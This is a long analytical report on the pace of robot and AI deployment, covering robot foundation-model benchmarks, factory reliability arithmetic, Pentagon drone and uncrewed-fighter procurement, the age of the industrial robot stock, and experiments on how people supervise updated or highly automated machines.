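Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) provides one clear before-and-after comparison, between the first and second versions of its On-Device model, which is small enough to run on a computer inside the robot. Researchers tested both versions on two types of robot that were not included in either version's main training. They gave each version increasing amounts of practice data for each task and measured how often it succeeded.

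| Robot | Version 1, most data | Version 2, most data |
|---|---|---|
| SO101, a small low-cost arm | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate, a two-armed robot | 33.3% | 75.6% |

On the SO101, the new version succeeded eight times as often, but failures, which an operator has to deal with, only halved, from 93.3 to 46.7 per cent. On the Dexmate, successes rose 2.3 times and failures fell by nearly two-thirds. The same improvement can therefore sound very large or fairly modest, depending on whether a company reports the success rate or the failure rate.

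The company does not give the number of trials, but the percentages all fit 45 attempts, since 34 successes out of 45 is 75.6 per cent and 15 out of 45 is 33.3 per cent. If 45 is correct, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the Dexmate are roughly 61 to 86 per cent for the new version and 21 to 48 per cent for the old one. These do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the company ran the test and chose the tasks, which may have suited the new version.

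Version 2 with the least practice data succeeded on the Dexmate 24.4 per cent of the time, less often than version 1 with the most. A factory that replaced a well-practised version 1 with version 2, and gave the new version little practice, could end up with a worse robot.

### What a success rate means on a production line

A robot that succeeds 99 times out of 100 sounds dependable. If it completes 1,000 cycles in a shift and every failed cycle stops the line, the expected number of stoppages is

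1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10

A robot that makes 1,000 attempts in an eight-hour shift and succeeds at 99% of them stops once every 48 minutes on average. The chance of a whole shift without a stoppage is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The table applies the same calculation to other success rates and assumes, for illustration, that a technician needs three minutes to clear each stoppage.

| Success per cycle | Stoppages per shift | Average time between them | Time spent clearing them |
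|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 8 hours | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 48 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 93.6% | 64 | 7.5 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| 75.6% | 244 | 2 minutes | 12 hours 12 minutes |

At 75.6 per cent, the Dexmate's best score, the repairs would take longer than the shift. Raising the rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine stoppages out of ten. Stoppages are more frequent when several robots work one after another. If five robots each succeed 99 per cent of the time and any of them can stop the line, there will be about 49 stoppages a shift.

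A failed cycle does not always stop a line, since a robot that drops a box can often pick it up again. Some failures, such as sealing the wrong item in a parcel, are more serious than a stoppage because nobody notices them. Failures also tend to come in groups. A camera knocked out of position may cause 30 failures in one hour and none for the rest of the week, which is easier to supervise than 30 failures spread evenly across the week.

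Short laboratory tests cannot show that a robot is reliable enough for a factory. A robot that succeeds in all 25 of its trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. On a line that runs 1,000 cycles a shift, that would mean about 110 stoppages. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 300 cycles without a failure. The line would complete these in under two and a half hours, but in a laboratory someone has to reset the objects by hand each time.

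Some developers now test on real work. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, reported a full shift at "96.4% autonomy" in an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026). Ultra does not define the term. If it means the share of working time, people took over for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it means the share of items packed without help, people stepped in about 43 times at 150 items an hour, a typical value on Ultra's chart. Either could be acceptable in a warehouse, but the second would interrupt a remote supervisor about every 11 minutes.

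Another customer, Weave, uses the same company's models to fold laundry. Weave reports that adding its own recordings to the model's main training halved how often its remote staff had to step in. These figures come from real customers' orders and clothes, but the companies have a commercial interest in publishing favorable figures.

### What happened when outsiders tested the robots

The largest independent comparison so far, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced much lower scores. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, it tested eight systems on four types of robot at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. Five systems were vision-language-action models. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were general-purpose AI models not built specifically for robots.

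In one part of the test, a local evaluator invented a task using whatever objects were at hand. Two systems then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the evaluator did not know which was which. Across 5,699 such comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any of six task categories. The average success rate was 30.7 per cent on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 per cent on those rated 9 or 10.

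The general AI models did surprisingly well. In 901 direct comparisons with robot models, they got further with the task 394 times, the robot models got further 265 times, and the rest were ties. In future, a robot's behaviour might change because an AI company has updated its chatbot, without any decision by the robot's manufacturer.

In the other part of the test, researchers trained five robot models on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test. Each model then had 25 trials per task. Although Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model was already 17 months old, it succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time on a two-armed robot. The tasks included sweeping with a dustpan and stacking cups. So a robot can be nearly useless at a new task in a new place even if it is quite dependable at the task it was trained for.

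Results also depended heavily on the robot. All the models failed every trial of all five tasks on a humanoid that had to walk as well as handle objects. Google DeepMind's humanoid scores are far higher, but they come from a different robot and the company's own tests, so the two results do not contradict each other.

A percentage score can also obscure how a robot failed. Nguyen and colleagues stopped testing one model on a drawer after a single trial, and another on a microwave after nine, because continuing was unsafe. They scored the remaining trials as zero, the same score a robot would get for failing to grasp anything.

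The test was not fully independent, because two of its authors work at the Allen Institute for AI, which developed MolmoAct2, the robot model that did best on the invented tasks. For two of the robots, all the robot models had also learned from recordings collected for MolmoAct2. Hiding the systems' names from evaluators reduces the risk of favouritism but cannot remove an advantage from the training data. The test did not include robot models from Google DeepMind or Figure, an American humanoid maker.

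### Why there is no common measure of progress

The same model can receive very different scores from different testers. In *RoboColosseum*, π0.5 succeeded 84 per cent of the time on a Franka research arm, against 42.4 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. On a cheaper arm, Nvidia's model was slightly ahead. In *LM-X* (2026), whose developers were testing their own competing model, GR00T N1.7 scored 50.7 per cent and π0.5 scored 36.4 per cent, over seven tasks with 20 trials each. The developers' model scored 73.5 per cent. The two papers used different tasks and robots. All three models had task-specific training, so the difference does not come from testing one of them without preparation.

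Shared benchmarks meant to solve this problem have multiplied since 2025. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 blind comparisons of seven models. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) set up another evaluation on real robots. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a cheap set-up that other laboratories can copy, but its researchers had time to test each model only once on each variation of a task.

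Simulation allows many more trials. *RoboDojo* (2026) covers 30 models, most of them tested in 150 trials per task. One of them, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged 8.8 per cent success. In the first season of *RoboColiseum* (2026), a separate project from *RoboColosseum*, one model scored 77.5 out of 100. The second season has different categories, such as precision and dexterity, so comparing scores between the seasons would not show whether robots had improved.

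Comparisons between pairs have another limitation. They rank the models of a given year, but if every model improves equally, the ranking stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating how difficult each task is as well as how able each model is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time, and one that is a point better succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. If organisers kept some old models and tasks in the test each year, they could measure progress on the same scale. The first round lasted only 41 days, which is too short to measure progress.

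Without such a series, nobody can support a claim that robots' general ability doubles every year, or predict from past scores when they will reach 99 per cent on unfamiliar work. Developers can show that a new model beats their previous one on chosen tasks, as Google DeepMind did. Sceptics can't support a claim that progress has stalled either, because the 0.4 per cent success rate on the hardest tasks is from autumn 2026 and no earlier result exists for the same tasks.

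## How quickly new machines replace old ones in armies and factories

A robot that does well in a test does not affect anyone's work until an army or company buys it and puts it into service. Procurement records and sales statistics can show how long that takes. They provide better information about the number of machines than about their abilities, because buyers seldom publish which software each machine runs or how often a person has to help it.

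### The usual pace for major weapons

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. Its latest review, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), reports an average of just over 12 years from the start of a programme to its first usable capability. At that point some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, but many others may still be using whatever it replaces.

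The average depends on which programmes are included. The 43 that have reached this point averaged 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have not reached it and are expected to average 149 months, or 12 years and five months. All 60 average about 11 years and five months, so "just over 12 years" seems to describe the unfinished programmes better than the whole group. A further 15 had no date to report or had a secret one. Cancellations can also make the average look better than it should, because a cancelled programme never adds a late delivery to it. The Air Force had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites when its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

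GAO's list consists largely of ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, so comparing its 12-year average with the weeks or months of an adaptation cycle in Ukraine would be unfair. The average does help explain why crews work with old machines for so long. A programme that starts in 2026 and takes the average time will deliver its weapon to the first users in about 2038, and they will have to manage with older equipment until then.

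Programmes that use the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases are supposed to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies, and that some finished without producing anything fit for use. Even on the faster route, therefore, a working weapon can come many years after a successful demonstration.

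### What Replicator delivered

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, partly to get around these delays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the goal was to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, all cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said they would help the United States overcome China's numerical advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The systems the Pentagon chose included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and several small drones.

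The Pentagon's target of thousands in two years was modest compared with the war that inspired it, in which observers estimated that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month. The Pentagon still missed the target. Several current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that deliveries by the deadline were in the hundreds, and a former official quoted by the Congressional Research Service agreed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is secret, so nobody outside the government can check it. But any number in the hundreds would be less than half of 2,000, the smallest number that "thousands" could mean.

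Officials told the trade outlet MeriTalk that the Pentagon had thousands more systems on contract. Operators cannot train on systems that have not arrived, but the contracts suggest that deliveries would continue. Supporters argue that Replicator's main achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. If they are right, later programmes should deliver faster.

The Pentagon keeps reorganising those programmes, which has made it harder to compare them with the original goal. In 2025 it moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command and gave the counter-drone work to a separate task force. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous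 Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants the command to be operational by October 2027, but Congress must approve it first, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. By mid-October another task force was absorbing the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

The most recent delivery total is far larger than Replicator's, but it consists mostly of counter-drone systems, a category that can include anything from a radar to a gunsight. In November 2026 the Pentagon said it had delivered more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems that year to Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* breaks this down into more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, about 1,300 one-way attack drones, and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The attack drones, boats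 and submarines made up between 5 and 6 per cent of the total.

Even so, 1,300 attack drones in about ten months is more than the hundreds of systems that Replicator delivered in two years. This is some evidence that the Pentagon is buying faster, though it also had more money and perhaps more urgent needs in 2026. The total is still far smaller than the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine reportedly used in three months of that year.

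The Pentagon plans much larger purchases. The Drone Dominance Program, which began in December 2025, is supposed to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second contest. These are only plans, and they don't specify how many of the drones will have anything more than remote control. Each drone will need somebody who can fly it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask how many people the Pentagon would need to operate thousands of new systems and how it would train them.

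### Uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force is moving much faster than GAO's average with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The first of the two models, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, flew in August 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* dates the production contracts for both models to 17 June 2026, less than a year after that flight. The Air Force says in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* that it awarded them four months ahead of schedule. Ryan (2026) reports in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first jet built at Anduril's Ohio factory left the production line in July.

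Anduril's model, the YFQ-44A, fired a missile for the first time in July. The YFQ-42A did so in November, 15 months after its first flight, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Both aircraft fired real missiles at simulated targets. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A while both aircraft were in the air. The pilot gave general orders, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026).

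These were all tests, and in late 2026 the aircraft were still not in regular service. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise* reports that four of them flew to Florida for an exercise alongside crewed fighters. In September an officer from the unit that experiments with the aircraft had said they had never taken part in a large-force exercise "for real". Few fighter pilots can therefore have learned what the aircraft will do when many others are flying nearby.

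The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) by the end of the decade, 500 ready for combat by 2032 and eventually about 1,000. Reaching the 2032 target would mean adding about 350 in two or three years. Whether it can may depend on funding. General Atomics said on 30 November, in *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), that it was building production aircraft with its own funds "as the government's funding plans mature".

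If the plans hold, the first 150 jets will arrive four or five years after the first flight. GAO starts counting when a programme begins, often long before anything flies, so this programme is not necessarily two or three times as fast as GAO's average. The wait is longer still if counted from demonstrations of the abilities the software needs. AI flew a modified F-16 in a mock dogfight in September 2023, and more than three years later the Air Force was still working out how to use uncrewed fighters in a large formation.

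### Five million factory robots

Factories buy far more robots than armies buy uncrewed jets. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number in use grew by 9 per cent to about 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

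China installed 354,000 new robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total and 20 per cent more than in 2024. Japan installed 19 per cent fewer than the year before, and Germany 8 per cent fewer. German carmakers' installations fell to their lowest level since the financial crisis of 2009, according to *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026), an account of the same statistics in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

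A technician in China is more likely to work with recent machines than one elsewhere. China had just over two million robots in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025), so it probably had no more than about 2.4 million a year later. It installed 649,000 across 2024 and 2025, so at least 27 per cent of its robots were under two years old, compared with about 18 per cent in the rest of the world.

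### How old the installed base is

The federation's figures also allow an estimate of how many robots worldwide are under three years old. Factories installed 603,000 in 2025, in Rzeczpospolita's more exact figure, and 542,000 in 2024. The number for 2023 must lie between 500,000 and 542,000, because the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) calls 2024 the second-highest year on record, after 2022, and the fourth in a row above 500,000. The stock at the end of 2025 was about 5.08 million, which is Evertiq's figure of 4,664,000 for 2024 plus 9 per cent. If nearly all the recent robots are still working, the share under three years old is

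(603,000 + 542,000 + 500,000) ÷ 5,080,000 ≈ 32 per cent

or 33 per cent with the higher number for 2023. Two robots out of three have therefore been in service for at least three years, even after a record year for sales.

Factories retire few of their robots each year. If they had kept every machine, the stock would have grown to about 5,267,000 in 2025, so about 187,000 robots, or 4 per cent of those working at the start of the year, must have gone out of service. That number depends partly on the federation's method. It has traditionally calculated the stock by assuming that a robot leaves service after 12 years, instead of asking factories which machines still run. If factories keep their robots longer than that, the stock is larger and older than the federation estimates.

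With a 12-year life and the same number of installations every year, 3/12 of the robots, or 25 per cent, would be under three years old. Growth makes the base younger. If installations rise by 7 per cent a year, the rate the federation expects after 2026, the share becomes

(1 − 1.07⁻³) ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻¹²) ≈ 33 per cent

which is close to the estimate from the actual figures.

The same arithmetic limits how quickly a new type of robot can spread. Suppose a new type went on sale at the start of 2026 and immediately made up a fixed share of all installations. The table is based on the federation's forecasts, extended to 2030 at 7 per cent growth a year, and on the assumption that the installed base keeps growing by 9 per cent a year.

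| New type's share of installations | Share of installed base, end of 2028 | Share of installed base, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 16% | 24% |
| 100% | 32% | 48% |

A new type of robot that won a fifth of the market on its first day would be a remarkable commercial success, but after three years it would still account for only about one robot in 16. Even if factories bought nothing else from 2026 on, older types would remain a slight majority at the end of 2030. These figures are averages, and a factory that opened with new machines would differ greatly from them, as would a plant that had bought nothing since 2016. Most technicians probably still have older robots to look after, often of several generations at once.

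A recently installed robot can still be an old kind of robot. Most of the robots that factories buy may well be arms that follow programmed paths, and the federation's release does not separate these from arms that run on a learned policy. The one-third figure therefore measures how recently the robots were installed, not how many have new abilities.

Turnover appears to be faster outside manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, 24 per cent more than in 2024. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, which includes carrying goods around warehouses. If shipments grew at that rate every year and the robots lasted 12 years, about half of those in service would be under three years old. One year's growth is weak evidence for such a trend, but warehouse workers may well meet new types of robot sooner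 than factory workers.

### Humanoids and learned policies at work

Humanoid robots attract much of the publicity about new factory machines. In January 2026 the International Federation of Robotics published *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). According to Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026*, one of the trends was that humanoids would have to prove their reliability and efficiency, so the industry's own association did not regard either as settled. Rzeczpospolita has reported that UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, opened a factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids. To tell whether this is production or a demonstration, an outsider would need to know how many robots work there, for how many hours, on which steps, and how often people intervene.

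Companies can choose figures that make a short trial sound long. Suppose one announces that its humanoid robot has moved 100,000 boxes. At 400 boxes an hour, that is 250 hours of work, or about six weeks of eight-hour shifts. It matters a great deal whether those hours were spread over two months or two years, because a robot that works one hour a day is probably idle the rest of the time until engineers can work on it. Supervision matters too, because if an employee watched throughout and picked up every dropped box, the company could report perfect results without having freed anyone for other work.

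Ultra's autonomy figure for its packing robots is more useful than a total of that kind, but it covers only one shift. A plant manager deciding how many supervisors to hire would need a figure covering several months, including weeks when the products or packaging changed.

Even if humanoid robots succeeded rapidly, they would take time to become a large share of the robots in use. A total of 100,000 humanoids working in factories would equal about 2 per cent of the industrial robots now in service. Supervisors in a few plants would have to learn how to work with them, while most supervisors elsewhere would never have seen one in person.

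### New abilities for old machines

Owners can upgrade a machine before it wears out by retrofitting it with new software or a new module. To retrofit a factory arm, for example, technicians might mount a camera above the conveyor and connect it to a separate computer. Software on the computer uses the image to locate each part and sends the position to the arm's original controller, which moves the arm there instead of to a stored position. The arm can now pick up parts that arrive at odd angles, but it has the same motors and brakes and takes just as long to stop.

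Retrofits can spread faster than new machines. If owners fitted an add-on module to 3 per cent of the world's industrial robots each year, about 500,000 robots would have one after three years. A new type of robot that made up a fifth of all sales would reach about 420,000 factory workstations in the same time. Ukrainian units have also retrofitted drones, adding guidance modules and thermal cameras to models they already had.

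However, retrofitting is not always quick. Two of the expensive programmes on GAO's list would give the B-52 bomber, last built by Boeing in 1962, new engines and a new radar. Changing a large aircraft means fitting new parts into a structure that wasn't designed for them, then testing how everything works together. The F-22 fighter, which entered service in 2005, flies as it did before, but its pilot can now direct a drone that can do things the F-22 cannot. This also gives the pilot another machine to keep track of.

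The Air Force has planned for retrofits to its new uncrewed jets by buying the software separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete to supply it, and all must follow a government-owned design standard so that their software can run on either model of the jet. Three of the six are competing for an initial contract in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six for six years.

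If both models ran the same software, they might respond to orders in much the same way, and fighter pilots would have less to learn. But the Air Force could also replace one company's software with another's on a jet that looks the same as it did the week before. Pilots will have some influence over which software is used, because the Air Force says it will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets their needs. Unless they are asked about both qualities, pilots may favour a program that wins simulated battles over one that is easy to predict.

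Retrofitting narrows the capability gap between old and new machines, at least for the function that the module adds, but it can make it harder to tell what a given machine can do. Sales statistics count a ten-year-old arm with a new camera as an old robot, and a new arm that repeats a stored path as a new one, so they may overstate or understate how far new abilities have spread. Workers can also misjudge a machine by its appearance. On a line where only some arms have cameras, one arm may always reach for the same spot while a similar-looking arm beside it reaches for wherever it detects a part. Someone who has learned to stand clear of the first could put a hand in the path of the second.

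## What experiments show about people supervising changing machines

Sales figures show roughly how often workers meet a changed machine, but not how they react to it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing those reactions experimentally. Participants used an advice-giving program rather than a robot, but the program changed halfway through the experiment and they had to work out how.

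### How a more accurate machine can make a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, describes the experiment. Bansal and colleagues hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, to play a game set on an assembly line. A program named Marvin advised each player whether a box was defective. Players who accepted the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press "compute", which always gave the correct answer but paid nothing.

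Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. A player who accepted all its answers would earn nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed. Its failures followed a rule, such as misjudging boxes that were both blue and square. The researchers set the correct answers at random, so nobody could learn to judge the boxes without help.

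Each player judged 150 boxes. After the first 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. Some players got a compatible update, which failed only on boxes the old version had got wrong, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made new mistakes on boxes the old version had judged correctly. For another group, the rule for failures stayed the same.

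The compatible update improved the players' results. With the incompatible one, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the new rule. Their results dropped after the change and then settled again.

The effect is clearer with a larger improvement. Suppose the error rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and a player has learned to press "compute" for exactly the 20 boxes in every 100 that the old version gets wrong. The new version judges those 20 correctly but misjudges 10 boxes of a kind the player has learned to trust it on. At the game's payment rates, 100 boxes turn out as follows.

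| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the program | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes the player computes | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong advice the player accepts | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Earnings | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.60 |

The program makes half as many errors, yet the player's earnings fall by more than 60 per cent. The high penalty for mistakes explains most of the drop. Without any penalty the player would still earn only $2.80, because the player spends time computing 20 boxes that the program now gets right.

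Relearning eventually makes the update worthwhile. The player loses 2 cents a box while the old habits last and gains 0.4 cents a box afterwards, so it takes five boxes to recover the loss from each box judged with the old habits. If relearning takes 20 boxes, the player breaks even after 120. If the developer releases another such update before then, the player is left worse off than if the program had never changed. This is a simple form of the pace gap, which can exist even when every update improves the program.

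Players in the game found out immediately whether each decision was right. A warehouse worker who sees a robot drop a parcel also gets quick feedback. But the pilot of a drone that loses its video link may never learn whether the software followed the wrong vehicle or the drone crashed. Relearning from incomplete evidence would presumably take longer.

### Measuring whether an update is compatible

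Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

In the example above, the old version gets 80 boxes right and the new one gets 70 of those 80 right, for a score of 87.5 per cent. An update that scores 100 per cent makes no new mistakes and should be safe for any user, whatever that user has learned to trust. A lower score may still be good enough for some users. If a program starts making mistakes about elderly patients, the update is risky for a doctor who trusted it on those patients but not for a colleague who always checked those cases.

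The researchers then tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained programs to predict whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would fail to repay and whether hospital patients would die. They used two types of program for each task, which gave six comparisons. Each old version learned from 200 examples and each new version from 5,000. The new version predicted better in all six comparisons, but it got wrong between 24 and 60 per cent of the cases that the old version had got right.

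Most real updates probably involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in training data, so they may be more compatible. But developers cannot assume that a program that makes fewer mistakes is still reliable where the old version was.

Robot makers could calculate the same score by running both versions through identical situations, but they usually publish only success rates. On the two-armed Dexmate robot, the older of Google DeepMind's two On-Device models succeeded in 33.3 per cent of attempts and the newer in 75.6 per cent. If each attempt represents a fixed situation, the newer model could have kept anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent of the older one's successes. An operator who relied on those successes would need to know how many, and which ones, the newer model kept.

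Developers can also train for compatibility. Training normally adjusts a program to reduce a penalty for its errors, called the loss. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version handled correctly counts double. The researchers found that developers could often improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. They also tried training the new program to imitate the old one's answers, but this encouraged it to copy the old mistakes.

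*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting an update to each user's experience. In tests on existing data, one version of the method improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 72 per cent for one simulated user and worsened it by 21 per cent for another. Personal updates could also cause problems on a factory floor, where several people share a robot, because a version adapted to one worker might surprise the next shift.

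### Drivers and their software

The experiment would be worth repeating with cars, because manufacturers can change how a car drives while it is parked overnight. Bansal and colleagues cited updates to Tesla's Autopilot in 2019 as an example of the problem.

Driver research has more often compared driving with and without automation. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine such studies because their results conflicted. Some researchers had found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

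Those comparisons help to show whether drivers watch an automated car closely enough to notice a change in its behaviour, but they do not test how drivers respond to one. To test that, researchers could have the same people drive the same route before and after an update, while a control group drove it both times with the old software. The control group would let them separate the effect of the update from the effect of practice.

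### More automation, and what happens when it fails

An update may also give a machine more of the work. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to study how people perform as automation increases. They considered four stages of a job: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within one stage or took over a later stage.

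The experiments used different tasks and measurements, so the researchers compared rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every increase.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
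| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt once it failed, which fits Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. The other two results are less certain. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. Workload fell in six, but people reported considerably more work in two others, and the average change in workload could easily be due to chance.

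Performance after a failure suffered most when the software went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure seems to come from just two experiments, because most of the experiments that crossed the boundary did not measure how people managed by hand after a failure. People who choose the action themselves have to keep track of what is happening, but they can stop doing so if they only approve the machine's choice.

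A drone update would cross this boundary if the software started choosing the target instead of only marking possible ones. If the result holds, the pilot would then be less prepared to take over, even if they had a button to cancel the attack.

These experiments compared different amounts of automation, and most did not change a system that people already knew well. They are therefore weaker evidence about how updates surprise people than about how people work with a highly automated machine. Their main result is about people, so it should still hold as the equipment changes.

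### One person and a hundred robots

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA's OFFSET programme tested whether one person could direct a large, mixed group of robots in a town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the final exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The paper's answer is yes, and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers "Absolutely".

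The robots were small quadcopters and wheeled vehicles costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched a mock town for printed tags that represented fighters, civilians, explosives and clues. Some tags could disable a robot with a short-range radio signal. The person in charge, called the swarm commander, worked indoors and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town and the robots in it.

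On the main days of the exercise, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots and added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The commander gave both kinds the same orders. On 16 November, when senior visitors came to watch, the commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes. Later in the shift the commander used 103 different vehicles, up to 30 of them simulated. A quadcopter's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so these vehicles were not all moving at once.

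Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload over 12 shifts. Rain moved four of the shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Software combined these readings every five seconds into a workload score out of 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

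The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, which is about 3 per cent, or roughly 31 minutes in 17 hours. But the overload was concentrated in difficult periods. While the visitors watched, 70 of 432 estimates, or 16 per cent, were in the overload range. The longest continuous overload in any shift lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the communication network kept failing.

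An average over a whole shift can therefore hide the minutes that matter most. The fan-out formula has a similar weakness because it assumes that robots need help at regular intervals. At Fort Campbell, when many robots were launched together, many often blocked one another at the same time. A busy spell may also affect a person after it ends, which psychologists call hysteresis. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) draws on earlier research into this effect.

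The workload scores are also uncertain. Visual work was probably a large part of the job, but an eye tracker would not fit inside the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average value from a computer model. That value was constant, so the score could not rise when the commander suddenly had too much to look at. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers filled in the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress probably made some scores too high, because it raises heart rate and breathing even when a person is standing still.

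The commanders usually reported less work than the software estimated. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's estimates averaged about 47. Both measures were highest on the visitors' day, so they are more convincing evidence of which shifts were hardest than of exactly when a person is overloaded.

### What the commander decided

The team wrote a plan before each mission and tested it in simulation. During the mission, the commander loaded the plan, started its stages, watched the results and gave additional orders, but did not steer the 100 robots or choose a task for each one. If the commander ordered a search of the outside of a building, for example, software could choose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and each robot planned its own route.

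Another team member often chose the plan and the orders, and the commander confirmed them by radio or in conversation. Other people placed the robots, changed their batteries and watched for danger. When too many quadcopters had been put out of action, someone had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived them.

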